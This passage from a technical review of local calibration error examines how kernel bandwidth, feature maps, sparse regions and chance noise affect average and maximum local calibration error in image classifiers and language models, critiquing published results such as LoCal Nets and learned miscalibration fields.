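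The paper gives no perfect-calibration baseline, which is the average LCE that a classifier with exactly correct confidences would get on the same images through chance alone. This baseline matters most for the 0.0411. If each neighbourhood held the equivalent of 100 equally weighted images and accuracy was near one half, chance would produce an average LCE of about 0.04. With 1,000 images per neighbourhood, it would produce about 0.013. Chance could also produce the hills and valleys on the map, because neighbouring anchors share most of their images and so have similar chance errors. The first bin may well contain real regions of over- and underconfidence, but the published figures are not enough to show that it does.

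### The LoCal Nets experiment

Barbera and colleagues report both the average and the maximum for eight methods, which makes it possible to see how often the two disagree. Their own method, LoCal Nets, attaches a small neural network to a trained classifier. It turns the classifier's features into a new vector of 50 features and a new list of class probabilities $\mathbf p_i$. Let $\mathbf q_i$ be the kernel-weighted class frequencies among the input's neighbours in the new feature space. Training minimises

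$$\frac1n\sum_i\big[d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf q_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf y_i,\mathbf q_i)\big].$$

The first term is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It pulls the predictions towards the local frequencies. The second is the cross-entropy between the true label and those frequencies, which draws similar images with the same label together. Both terms have equal weight ($\lambda=1$). Once trained, the network no longer needs to look up neighbours.

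The experiment used three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and TissueMNIST contains medical images in eight classes. The classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, except for a larger ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100.

Calibration metrics need large test sets, so Barbera and colleagues changed the usual splits. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained on 45% of the original training images, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 45%. They used the original test images for recalibration. For TissueMNIST, they divided the training images into halves of about 82,500, one for training and one for testing, and recalibrated on about 40,000 others. They fitted each method on 90% of the recalibration images and validated it on the other 10%. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

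The baselines include the uncalibrated classifier, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the classifier's raw scores, and Dirichlet calibration transforms the whole list of class probabilities. K-Cal learns new features and predicts directly from the labels of an input's neighbours. Barbera and colleagues tested K-Cal in its original form and in a variant trained with the LoCal Nets loss. The table gives means over the five seeds.

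| Method | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 MLCE | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 MLCE | TissueMNIST average | TissueMNIST MLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCal Nets | 0.0079 | 0.628 | 0.0024 | 0.702 | 0.0144 | 0.729 |
| K-Cal, LoCal Nets loss | 0.0086 | 0.819 | 0.0043 | 0.758 | 0.0177 | 0.691 |
| K-Cal, original | 0.0095 | 0.792 | 0.0043 | 0.759 | 0.0165 | 0.718 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0099 | 0.813 | 0.0027 | 0.812 | 0.0276 | 0.964 |
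| Isotonic regression | 0.0115 | 0.798 | 0.0031 | 0.805 | 0.0360 | 0.961 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0127 | 0.820 | 0.0034 | 0.824 | 0.0413 | 0.962 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0180 | 0.854 | 0.0053 | 0.703 | 0.0418 | 0.952 |
| No recalibration | 0.0154 | 0.874 | 0.0032 | 0.825 | 0.0768 | 0.970 |

LoCal Nets has the lowest average on all three datasets and by far the lowest maximum on CIFAR-10. There, it cuts the average by 49% and the maximum by 28% compared with no recalibration. (An illustration in the paper gives 36% and 64%, which do not match its detailed results.) The measurements use the same bandwidth of 10 that LoCal Nets uses in training, which may favour it.

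On CIFAR-100, Platt scaling has the worst average of the eight, worse even than no recalibration, but its maximum of 0.703 is almost the same as the 0.702 of LoCal Nets. The standard deviation over seeds is 0.041 for Platt scaling and 0.007 for LoCal Nets, so a single run of Platt scaling could easily look much better or worse. Barbera and colleagues attribute Platt scaling's good maximum to the small number of images per class, which favours methods with few parameters, but that should have helped its average as well.

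On TissueMNIST, LoCal Nets has the best average, but the K-Cal variant has a lower maximum (0.691 against 0.729). This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the difference is about one standard deviation and the K-Cal variant uses the LoCal Nets loss.

The average and the maximum diverge most clearly in the table for Dirichlet calibration on the same dataset. It lowers the average by 64%, from 0.0768 to 0.0276, and has the best ECE of all the methods, but its maximum only falls from 0.970 to 0.964. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Platt scaling also roughly halve the average and leave the maximum above 0.95. These methods remove much of the local error on average but leave the worst neighbourhood about as bad as before, which the averages alone would not show. However, the maximum may not come from a whole region of bad predictions, because a single confident mistake can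 push the class-wise error close to its limit of 1 if the neighbours carry little weight.

*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) compared 21 methods on six tabular datasets, mostly medical, and reported LCE values between 0.54 and 0.75. These values are too large to be averages over inputs, because the mean squared error of the predictions was about 0.1 and average LCE could hardly exceed the square root of that, about 0.3. Across methods, the rank correlation between LCE and squared error was only 0.21, compared with 0.94 between ECE and squared error. Methods that separated the two outcomes better tended to have a higher LCE.

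Lavi and colleagues conclude that squared error and log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, are better primary metrics. The correlations alone do not justify this conclusion, because they would be low whether LCE detected errors that the averages miss or mostly reflected noise.

### The effect of dividing by the number of classes

The averages in the table are much smaller than the maxima, largely because Barbera and colleagues divide only the average by the number of classes. So LoCal Nets' maximum of 0.702 and average of 0.0024 on CIFAR-100 do not show that the errors are concentrated in a few places. The limits on the share of affected inputs also do not apply, because they require both figures to be on the same scale.

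For the same reason, averages from datasets with different numbers of classes aren't comparable. LoCal Nets has about three times as much total error per image on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 (0.24 against 0.079), but its average is about three times lower (0.0024 against 0.0079) because the total is divided by 100 classes instead of 10.

### Summaries between the average and the maximum

The most complete summary is the full distribution of LCE over the test inputs. Luo and colleagues plot it for their two ImageNet bins as a cumulative curve of the share of images with an LCE below each value. An evaluation that compares many classifiers needs a shorter summary, such as a high quantile, the mean LCE of the worst 5% of inputs, or the share of inputs with an LCE above a tolerance. Here are all three for the four invented classifiers, with a tolerance of 0.05.

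| Classifier | Average LCE | 95th percentile | Mean of worst 5% | Share above 0.05 | MLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: off by 0.02 everywhere | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.02 |
| B: off by 0.50 on 4% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 | 4% | 0.50 |
| C: off by 0.50 on 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| D: off by 0.10 everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |

The 95th percentile misses B's problem because the old scanner accounts for only 4% of the images. A quantile misses any region smaller than the share of images above its cut-off, however large the error there. The share above a tolerance includes B's region, but it would be the same if the error there were 0.06 instead of 0.50.

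The mean of the worst 5% reflects both the size of the errors and how common they are. It also has a useful interpretation, which comes from Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They study the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. If we take LCE as the loss and write $q_u$ for its $u$-quantile, their result becomes

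$$T_\alpha=\max_{\text{groups with share}\,\ge\,\alpha}\big(\text{mean LCE in the group}\big)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_{1-t}\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is the mean LCE of the worst share $\alpha$ of inputs. The two sides are equal because the group with the highest mean consists of the inputs with the highest LCE. B's figure of 0.40 therefore means that no group making up 5% or more of the images has a mean LCE above 0.40, whether or not we named the group in advance. The formula gives the average LCE when $\alpha=1$ and, for $n$ test inputs, the maximum LCE over those inputs when $\alpha=1/n$.

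To choose $\alpha$, Li and colleagues suggest starting from the smallest group that the classifier has to serve well. For example, in a dataset on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, they want to cover patients aged 50 or older of every race, so they set $\alpha$ to 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

We can also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ that meets it. If we accept a mean LCE of 0.10, the smallest $\alpha$ for B is 20%, since its tail mean is $0.02/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 4%. Every group that makes up 20% or more of the images is within the limit, but some smaller groups are not. For C, the smallest $\alpha$ is 0.5%.

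The worst 5% of inputs do not have to lie close together, so the tail mean may combine several unrelated regions. The tail mean can also exceed the calibration error of these inputs taken as one group. If the classifier is overconfident on half of the group and underconfident on the other half, the errors cancel in the group's average residual but not in its mean LCE.

Medical statisticians already report average and maximum calibration errors for risk predictions. *Package 'pmcalibration'*, the manual of a statistical software package, defines the average, median, 90th percentile and maximum of the absolute differences between predicted risks and the risks given by a fitted calibration curve. The curve depends only on the predicted risk, so these summaries miss errors that cancel between different kinds of patient.

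To look for such errors, *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model*, a study of breast cancer recurrence, reports the first three figures separately for subgroups of patients. Among patients who had drug treatment before surgery, the average error in the predicted five-year risk of recurrence in or near the breast was 0.019, and the 90th percentile was 0.032. Among the other patients, the figures were 0.003 and 0.005. In the first group, the uncertainty interval for the 90th percentile (0.002 to 0.069) was about three times as wide as the interval for the average (0.009 to 0.032).

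Figures further into the tail are based on fewer patients, and the maximum can be based on very few. For this reason, *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, warns against reading too much into large deviations at predicted risks that few people have. It reports an average over 100 risk groups, weighted by group size, alongside the calibration curve.

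## How features and bandwidth decide which region is found

The worst neighbourhood depends on the feature map and the bandwidth. Changing either can move it to different inputs and change the MLCE, even though the classifier stays the same.

With a bandwidth of 0.5, changing the feature map can lower the MLCE of the ten invented cases from 0.44 to 0.25. The original value was 0.44 because the three correct predictions in the 0.4–0.5 bin lay close together and the three wrong ones lay elsewhere. Suppose a second feature map uses the same six positions (0, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4) but places the cases in the order 1 to 6, so that correct and wrong predictions alternate. The largest LCE in that bin falls to 0.21, and the MLCE of 0.25 now comes from the other bin, around case 8. Neither feature map is wrong, but only the first happens to arrange the inputs by something related to the classifier's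 errors.

The bandwidth is meaningful only relative to the scale of the features, because the kernel depends only on their ratio. Multiplying every feature in the first feature map by 5 has the same effect as dividing the bandwidth by 5, and it raises MLCE from 0.44 to 0.58. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the bandwidth of 0.2 in Luo and colleagues' ImageNet map describes larger or smaller neighbourhoods than the 10 that Barbera and colleagues use. To interpret an MLCE, readers need to know the network and layer that supplied the features, any rescaling or reduction of them, the kernel and the bandwidth. It also helps to show some of the inputs with the most weight at the worst anchor.

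### Features from a trained network

For photographs, Luo and colleagues use features from Inception-v3, a network separate from the classifier under test. For tabular data, they use the classifier's own last hidden layer. A classifier computes its output from its last hidden layer alone, so two inputs with identical features there always get identical probabilities. If a classifier's output doesn't depend on which scanner took an X-ray, its last hidden layer may not record the scanner. No neighbourhood in that layer could then separate the old scanner's images from the others, even if the classifier is badly calibrated on them.

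A separate network may keep the distinction, but one trained on everyday photographs wasn't trained to tell scanners apart either. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their metric is limited by the quality of its feature space, and they leave the search for better feature spaces to future work.

They repeated their ImageNet comparison with features from other networks: AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ResNet101. They also ran their recalibration method, LoRe, with AlexNet features and then measured MLCE with Inception or DenseNet features. In all these versions, LoRe had the lowest MLCE over a wide range of bandwidths.

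This is good evidence that LoRe's advantage does not depend on measuring it with the features LoRe used, but it doesn't show whether the worst region is the same under different networks. The recalibration methods could rank identically under two feature maps even if the worst neighbourhood is among dogs under one and among kitchen tools under the other. One could test this by taking the images with the most weight at the worst anchor under one feature map and checking whether they also have a high LCE under another.

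### What t-SNE and PCA do to distances

Luo and colleagues usually reduce the dimension of the network's features before measuring distances. They use t-SNE to get two or three dimensions, or principal component analysis (PCA) to get 50 dimensions for images and 20 for tabular data.

PCA keeps the directions in which the features vary most and drops the others. This can only shrink the straight-line distances between inputs, and large ones mostly stay large. But the dropped directions may contain the distinction we need. If the old scanner changes images much less than patients differ from one another, PCA may discard the scanner's effect.

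t-SNE distorts distances much more, because it is designed to preserve neighbours. For each input $i$ with original features $z_i$, it first turns distances into probabilities,

$$p_{j\mid i}\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\tau_i^2}\right),$$

and chooses the width $\tau_i$ separately for each input so that every input has about the same effective number of neighbours, say 30. It then moves points around on a low-dimensional map until similar probabilities, computed from map distances with a heavier-tailed formula, match the original ones as closely as possible.

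t-SNE sets a separate width for each image, which largely removes differences in density. Suppose that neighbouring images are typically 1 unit apart in a common category and 10 units apart in a rare one. t-SNE gives both about 30 effective neighbours and tends to draw them with similar spacing. A fixed bandwidth on the map then corresponds to a radius in the original features that is about ten times as large around the rare images as around the common ones. This gives rare images more neighbours, which steadies the estimate, but those neighbours may have little in common with them.

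The t-SNE matching criterion heavily penalises a map that separates true neighbours, but only lightly penalises one that places distant points side by side. Distances between clusters on the map carry little information, and a single group can be split into several pieces. An area of high LCE on a t-SNE map, such as the cluster that Luo and colleagues found on ImageNet, therefore may not be one compact group in the original features.

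t-SNE can also produce a different map from each random start, which can change the MLCE even though the classifier hasn't changed. Standard t-SNE has no formula for adding a new input to an existing map, so anyone monitoring a deployed classifier has to recompute the map or use a variant that learns one. PCA has neither problem, so it is easier to use for repeated measurements.

### Choosing the bandwidth

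Luo and colleagues choose the bandwidth by eye, picking a point between the two extremes on their ImageNet curve of MLCE against bandwidth. They settle on 0.2 for three-dimensional t-SNE features and 0.4 for 50-dimensional PCA features. They use the same two values for their experiments on faces, crime rates and reoffending, although the spread of a t-SNE map depends on the number of points and the settings.

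The curve cannot be used to distinguish noise from real badly calibrated regions, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce a curve of much the same shape. Any point in the middle of that classifier's curve would suggest a badly calibrated region that does not exist.

Barbera and colleagues describe the trade-off more formally. They prove an upper limit on the average LCE of a classifier that meets their definition of local calibration. One term in this limit grows as the kernel concentrates its weight on fewer neighbours. Another grows with the distance to those neighbours. If $w_{ij}$ is the normalised weight of case $j$ at anchor $i$ and the predicted probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of feature distance, the second term is, apart from an expectation over samples,

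$$\frac{L}{n}\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\lVert\phi(x_j)-\phi(x_i)\rVert_1 .$$

For example, if $L$ is 0.1 and the weighted distance to neighbours averages 2, this term is 0.2. The theorem does not give a bandwidth, and Barbera and colleagues list the need to tune it carefully as a limitation of their method. They suggest replacing fixed kernels with adaptive or learned ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose the bandwidth more objectively. For each candidate bandwidth, they estimate the average residual around each validation case, correct the case's confidence by that amount, and compute the squared error of the corrected confidences. They then select the bandwidth with the lowest error. The error rises if the bandwidth is so small that the corrections fit noise, while corrections made with too large a bandwidth miss real regions.

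This procedure would work equally well with Luo and colleagues' fixed features. But squared error is an average, so a badly calibrated region with 1% of the inputs hardly affects it, and the chosen bandwidth may be too large to isolate that region. It's safer to report MLCE at several bandwidths around the chosen one.

### Overconfidence in sparse regions

There is evidence that calibration differs between the crowded and the empty parts of a feature space. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, tested 504 ImageNet classifiers that were publicly available at the time. They defined the proximity of an image as

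$$D(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)\right),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are its ten nearest neighbours in the validation set. They measured distance in the layer just before each classifier's output. A low $D$ means that the image has no close neighbours.

To separate the effect of proximity from that of confidence, they split the images into five equal groups by proximity and compared the highest group with the lowest. They drew 10,000 images at random from the high group and matched each with an image of similar confidence from the low group. Then they repeated this with the groups swapped and merged the results. If a given confidence meant the same accuracy regardless of proximity, the classifier would be equally accurate on the two merged groups.

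The accuracies differed significantly at the 5% level for over 80% of the classifiers, and for 72% after correcting for the number of tests. At the same confidence, most classifiers were less accurate on the isolated images. Xiong and colleagues call this proximity bias. It tended to be larger in more accurate classifiers, and among these, larger in transformers than in convolutional networks. Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce it.

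With about 20,000 images in each merged group, even a gap of just under one percentage point is statistically significant. The percentages describe image classifiers from 2023 or earlier. Overfitting may be part of the cause. In one comparison, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images in sparse regions, but 0.6 points higher in dense ones.

Proximity bias can cancel out in ECE like any other local error. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose proximity-informed ECE, which compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of proximity. For a temperature-scaled classifier of Yahoo questions, ECE was 0.0050 and proximity-informed ECE was 0.0222. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because dividing the cases into more groups makes each group's accuracy noisier.

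Barbera and colleagues (2025, published in 2026) argue that existing definitions of multiclass calibration are vulnerable to proximity bias because they ignore distances between inputs. They also distinguish density from position. Suppose a classifier is overconfident by 0.2 on isolated photographs of deep-sea fish and underconfident by 0.2 on equally isolated ones of antique instruments. Both groups have the same proximity, so a metric that groups inputs by proximity averages their errors to zero. LCE separates the two groups if the feature map places them far apart.

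Because of proximity bias, a high LCE in a sparse region is plausible, and we should not dismiss it as noise. But the estimate also relies on the fewest cases in sparse regions. Whether an input counts as isolated depends on the features. Xiong and colleagues measure distance in each classifier's own feature space, so an image can be isolated for one classifier and not for another.

### Clusters instead of kernels

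We can also divide the feature space into a fixed number of clusters and measure calibration in each, instead of centring a neighbourhood on every input. To recalibrate a classifier by cluster, Lavi and colleagues run K-means, which groups points around $K$ centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, on features taken from the classifier. For ensembles of decision trees, these features record which leaf of each tree an input falls into, or how much each variable contributed to the prediction (SHAP values). For neural networks, they are internal activations.

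Each cluster gets its own recalibration function, and a penalty keeps it close to a function fitted to all the data. An input's final probability is a weighted mixture of the clusters' results, with weights

$$w_k(x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-d^2(\phi(x),\mu_k)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-d^2(\phi(x),\mu_j)\big)},$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles.

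Clusters are easier to describe than kernel neighbourhoods. In a dataset of 5,110 people, a clustering method found four groups. In one, the middle half of the people were aged 60 to 78 and 14.9% had had a stroke. In another, the middle half were aged 13 to 29 and almost none had had a stroke. A doctor can understand and check such groups. To find the worst-calibrated group, we would compare each group's average predicted risk with its stroke rate. This gives only four candidates for the maximum, compared with thousands when every input is an anchor.

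The drawback is that opposite errors within a cluster cancel. The number of clusters, $K$, has much the same role as the bandwidth. Lavi and colleagues used four by default for tabular data, which is very coarse, and tried up to 50 for images and text. The mixture weights also have an implicit, fixed bandwidth, because their formula has no adjustable scale. If an input lies exactly on one of four centres and at right angles to the other three, its own cluster gets only 1/(1 + 3 × 0.37), or 48%, of the weight.

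The choice of features also matters for clusters. With Platt scaling as the recalibration function, LCE was 0.57 when Lavi and colleagues formed clusters from tree leaves, 0.66 with SHAP values and 0.73 with the original variables. Without clusters it was 0.58. Log-loss stayed between 0.298 and 0.300 in all four versions.

### Learning features that expose miscalibration

The feature maps described so far come from networks trained for another purpose, so they separate overconfident from underconfident regions only by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (May 2026) train a feature map specifically to separate them.

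What they want to estimate is the expected residual at each input, which they call the miscalibration field:

$$\delta(x)=\mathbb E[R\mid X=x].$$

With the residual as confidence minus correctness, a positive field means overconfidence. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar subtract confidence from correctness, so their signs are the other way round.) Their estimate, $\hat\delta_\phi(x)$, is a kernel-weighted mean of the residuals, like the signed local error $s_\gamma(x)$, but with a Gaussian kernel:

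$$k_\gamma(x,x_i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

The estimate differs in two other ways. It does not use confidence bins, so the feature map must separate errors at different confidence levels. For validation and test cases, the mean covers only training cases, so a case's own outcome never enters its estimate.

The feature map $\phi$ is a small neural network. Its input is a vector that represents the case, and its output is a vector of length 1, which fixes the scale on which the bandwidth operates. The network learns to maximise

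$$J(\phi)=\frac1n\sum_i\hat\delta_\phi(x_i)^2 .$$

The two kinds of input at confidence 0.8, with average residuals of −0.15 and +0.15, show why this works. If the features mix the two kinds, their residuals cancel in every neighbourhood and $J$ is zero. $J$ rises to about 0.15² = 0.0225 if the features separate them, because every estimate is then close to ±0.15.

The network can score far higher by moving every training case away from all the others. Each estimate then becomes the case's own residual, which is −0.2 for a correct prediction and +0.8 for a wrong one. This gives $J$ = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, about seven times the value that reflects real miscalibration. Nearly all of the 0.16 comes from the random outcomes of individual cases. Stretching the features this way has the same effect as shrinking the bandwidth toward zero in MLCE.

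To prevent this collapse, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a penalty for neighbourhoods with too little mass. The mass of case $i$ is its total kernel weight, $m_i=\sum_j k_\gamma(x_i,x_j)$, and the network minimises

$$-J(\phi)+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i\big[\max(0,\;m_{\min}-m_i)\big]^2,\qquad m_{\min}=20.$$

An isolated case has only its own mass of 1, so its penalty is (20 − 1)² = 361 times $\lambda$. In our example, isolating a case gains 0.16 − 0.0225 = 0.1375, and the penalty outweighs this gain once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0004. This fits their experiments on synthetic data, where small bandwidths gave unstable results with a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or less and good results with a $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.01. Training uses batches of 1,024 cases, so a mass of 20 corresponds to about 2% of the batch.

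The penalty rules out isolated cases but not every kind of overfitting. A flexible network could still gather 20 wrong predictions in one place and 20 correct ones in another by memorising which is which. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore use the squared error of corrected confidences on validation cases to decide when to stop training and to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, since memorised groups do not reduce that error.

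The first tests used artificial data with a known field. In one dataset of 10,000 cases, the errors in three clusters nearly cancelled in the overall reliability curve, but the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on test cases. In another dataset, the field rose and fell in waves across the input space. Choosing the settings by validation error usually gave nearly the same correlation as the best possible choice, with a median loss of 0.008. When the miscalibration was weak, however, the loss reached 0.56 in one experiment. A neural network that predicted the residuals directly, without averaging over neighbours, failed on the shortest waves.

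### Hidden regions in twelve language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this method to study twelve base language models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice questions. MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, and MedMCQA covers medicine. For these three, the confidence is the probability of the model's preferred answer letter, after rescaling the probabilities of all the letters to add up to 1. The fourth dataset, HH-RLHF, asks which of two responses a human preferred. The score for this dataset is the model's probability for the first response, even when it is below one half.

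The feature network's input was the model's final hidden state, the vector from which a language model predicts its next word. For each of the 48 model-dataset pairs, the cases were split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Test cases with an estimated field above 0.05 formed an overconfident slice, and those below −0.05 formed an underconfident slice. The worst-slice gap is the smoothed ECE of the worse slice minus the smoothed ECE of the whole test set.

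Comparing against the whole test set is especially important for HH-RLHF. Suppose a model gives the first response a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, and 0.1 when it is 0.3. The residuals are +0.2 and −0.2, so the method would find two slices with opposite errors. But an ordinary reliability curve already shows both errors, because they occur at different scores. The overall smoothed ECE is also about 0.2, so the gap between local and overall error is correctly close to zero.

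The gap was at least 0.06 for seven of the twelve models on HH-RLHF, six on MMLU, three on MedMCQA and two on MMLU-Pro, a total of 18 pairs of model and dataset. This total did not depend much on the threshold of 0.05 for the slices. Thresholds between 0.01 and 0.15 gave 14 to 20 pairs.

Most of the worst slices in these pairs are clearly large, but the average size of 41% that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report is probably too high. The 18 slice sizes in their detailed results average 26% and range from 0.7% to 48%. Several of the uncertainty intervals for these sizes also have zero width, which resampling thousands of cases should not produce.

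The smallest slice deserves particular caution because it contains roughly eight questions. It comes from the smallest Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, where the gap is one of the largest, at 0.110. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and so about 1,200 test cases, and the slice is 0.7% of those.

The study also shows how much the feature map matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the analysis without the feature network, using the raw hidden states as features. The estimated fields varied little from input to input and mostly indicated overconfidence everywhere. The worst-slice gap was above zero in 58% of the pairs, compared with 80% for the learned features. Someone using only the raw hidden states could easily have concluded that these models are a little overconfident in general and have no hidden regions.

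However, a region found with the learned features may have no description in ordinary terms, which makes it hard to explain to users or to fix with more training data. On MMLU-Pro, the raw hidden states of one Qwen model group the questions partly by subject. In the learned space, the subjects are mixed, and questions lie close together because the model makes similar calibration errors on them.

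### Could the learned features have found noise?

A network that searches for features with large average residuals will find some even in random data. The first safeguard is to split the data and train the feature network without the test outcomes. A pattern that exists only by chance in the training cases should then not reappear in the test cases.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran a permutation test on six of the 48 pairs. They shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, repeated the entire procedure 20 times for each pair, and measured the resulting slices on the unshuffled test data. In this table, spread is the standard deviation of the estimated field over test cases.

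| Dataset and model | Spread | Spread, shuffled | Gap | Gap, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3 14B | 0.173 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3 3B | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 8B | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.137 | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

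In all six pairs, the real gap is well above the average gap for shuffled data, and the shuffled gaps vary little between repetitions. This is strong evidence that these six models have real regions of worse calibration. For the two Qwen models, however, the shuffled average is almost half the real gap. For Qwen3 8B, it is 0.063, which exceeds the 0.06 that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use as the cut-off for a substantial gap. They chose the six pairs because these had already shown moderate or high variation, so the pairs are not a random sample.

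The spread is much less informative than the gap. For Qwen3 8B and the Llama model on MMLU, the spread is nearly as large after shuffling as before. This weakens another of the paper's findings, that in several model families calibration varies more across inputs for larger models, because that comparison relies on the spread.

Shuffling also tests more than noise, because it makes the outcomes unrelated to the scores and so leaves the model miscalibrated. On HH-RLHF, where the first response wins about half the time, an input with a score of 0.9 has an expected residual of 0.4 after shuffling. This pattern is real in the shuffled data, so the feature network can learn it. It may account for much of the large shuffled spreads that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute to random fluctuations. Simulating outcomes from well-calibrated confidences would test the effect of noise more directly.

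Retraining the feature network on the same six pairs with different random seeds produced estimated fields with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 between runs. The fields agreed on the direction of the error for 79% to 91% of test cases. All the runs used the same training data, so this check cannot detect a chance pattern in those data.

Each of the 48 pairs has a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the test cases. For Qwen3 8B, the interval is 0.116 to 0.148 on HH-RLHF and 0.029 to 0.102 on the much smaller MMLU-Pro. The feature map and the slices stay fixed during resampling, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from learning the features and from picking the worse of two slices.

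The evidence for hidden regions is therefore good for the six audited pairs and weaker for the other 42, which have only the held-out test and the bootstrap. Most of the slices behind this evidence contain hundreds or thousands of test cases. An MLCE in the learned feature space would instead rest on a single neighbourhood, selected from thousands of anchors after a search over feature maps, so chance would influence it far more.

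## Why sparse regions inflate the estimated maximum

An LCE estimated from few cases can be large by chance alone. MLCE is the largest of thousands of LCEs, so it tends to come from the neighbourhoods where chance has moved the estimate furthest from zero, which are mostly those with the fewest cases.

### The noise in one local error

Take one anchor point and hold the inputs fixed, so that only the outcomes (correct or wrong) are random. The signed local error is a weighted mean of residuals, $s_\gamma(x)=\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $w_i$ is the kernel weight of case $i$ divided by the total weight. If case $i$ has a true probability $a_i$ of being correct, its residual has variance $a_i(1-a_i)$. The outcomes are independent of one another, so

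$$\mathrm{Var}\big(s_\gamma(x)\big)=\sum_i w_i^2\,a_i(1-a_i)\;\approx\;\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}},\qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i k_\gamma(x,x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i k_\gamma(x,x_i)^2}.$$

The approximation holds if the $a_i$ are all close to some value $p$. The effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally noisy estimate. If 50 cases have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 50.

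For the anchor at case 1 in our ten-case example, the six weights sum to 2.406 and their squares sum to 1.68. Although six cases contribute, the effective sample size is only 2.406²/1.68 ≈ 3.4. With $p = 0.45$, the standard deviation of the signed error is $\sqrt{0.2475/3.4}\approx 0.27$. The LCE of 0.44 is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, so it is weak evidence that the region is badly calibrated.

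Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove a similar result using the kernel mass, the sum of the weights. For a kernel that never exceeds 1, the variance is at most 0.25 divided by the mass. Their minimum mass of 20 therefore keeps the standard deviation below about 0.11 for a fixed feature map. The effective sample size is never smaller than the mass and can be much larger. For example, 10,000 cases with a weight of 0.001 each have a mass of only 10, but their weighted average has the same variance as a plain average of 10,000 cases.

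The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. At an accuracy of 0.9, it is 0.095 for 10 effective cases, 0.03 for 100 and 0.0095 for 1,000. At an accuracy of 0.5, these figures are about two thirds higher.

At very high confidence, the standard deviation can make a large LCE seem less likely than it is, because mistakes are rare and each one has a large residual. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidence 0.99 in a region of ten cases. The standard deviation is 0.03. Two mistakes among the ten give an LCE of 0.19, about six standard deviations from zero, which would be practically impossible under a normal distribution. The actual probability is 0.4%, so we should expect about four such results among 1,000 regions like this one.

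### The anchor's own outcome

In Luo and colleagues' formula, an evaluated anchor's own residual counts with a weight of 1. If $m$ is the total weight around case $j$, we can split the estimate into two parts:

$$s_\gamma(x_j)=\frac1m\,r_j+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)s_\gamma^{(-j)}(x_j),$$

where $s_\gamma^{(-j)}$ is the weighted mean of the other cases' residuals. In a crowded region $m$ may be in the hundreds, and the anchor's own outcome hardly matters. If $m$ is 2, the anchor supplies half of the estimate. A wrong prediction at confidence 0.9 then adds 0.45 to the signed error, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated everywhere.

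Case 8 in our example is a wrong prediction at confidence 0.94 among three correct ones. Its LCE is 0.25 (overconfidence) with its own outcome and 0.05 (underconfidence) without it. At case 1, leaving out the anchor lowers LCE from 0.44 to 0.34.

However, leaving out the anchor does not always lower the maximum. Case 8 is still a neighbour of cases 7, 9 and 10, and each of their averages now includes three cases instead of four. At case 7, LCE rises to 0.36, which becomes the new MLCE. The worst anchor is now in a different confidence bin, and its value still comes almost entirely from one mistake.

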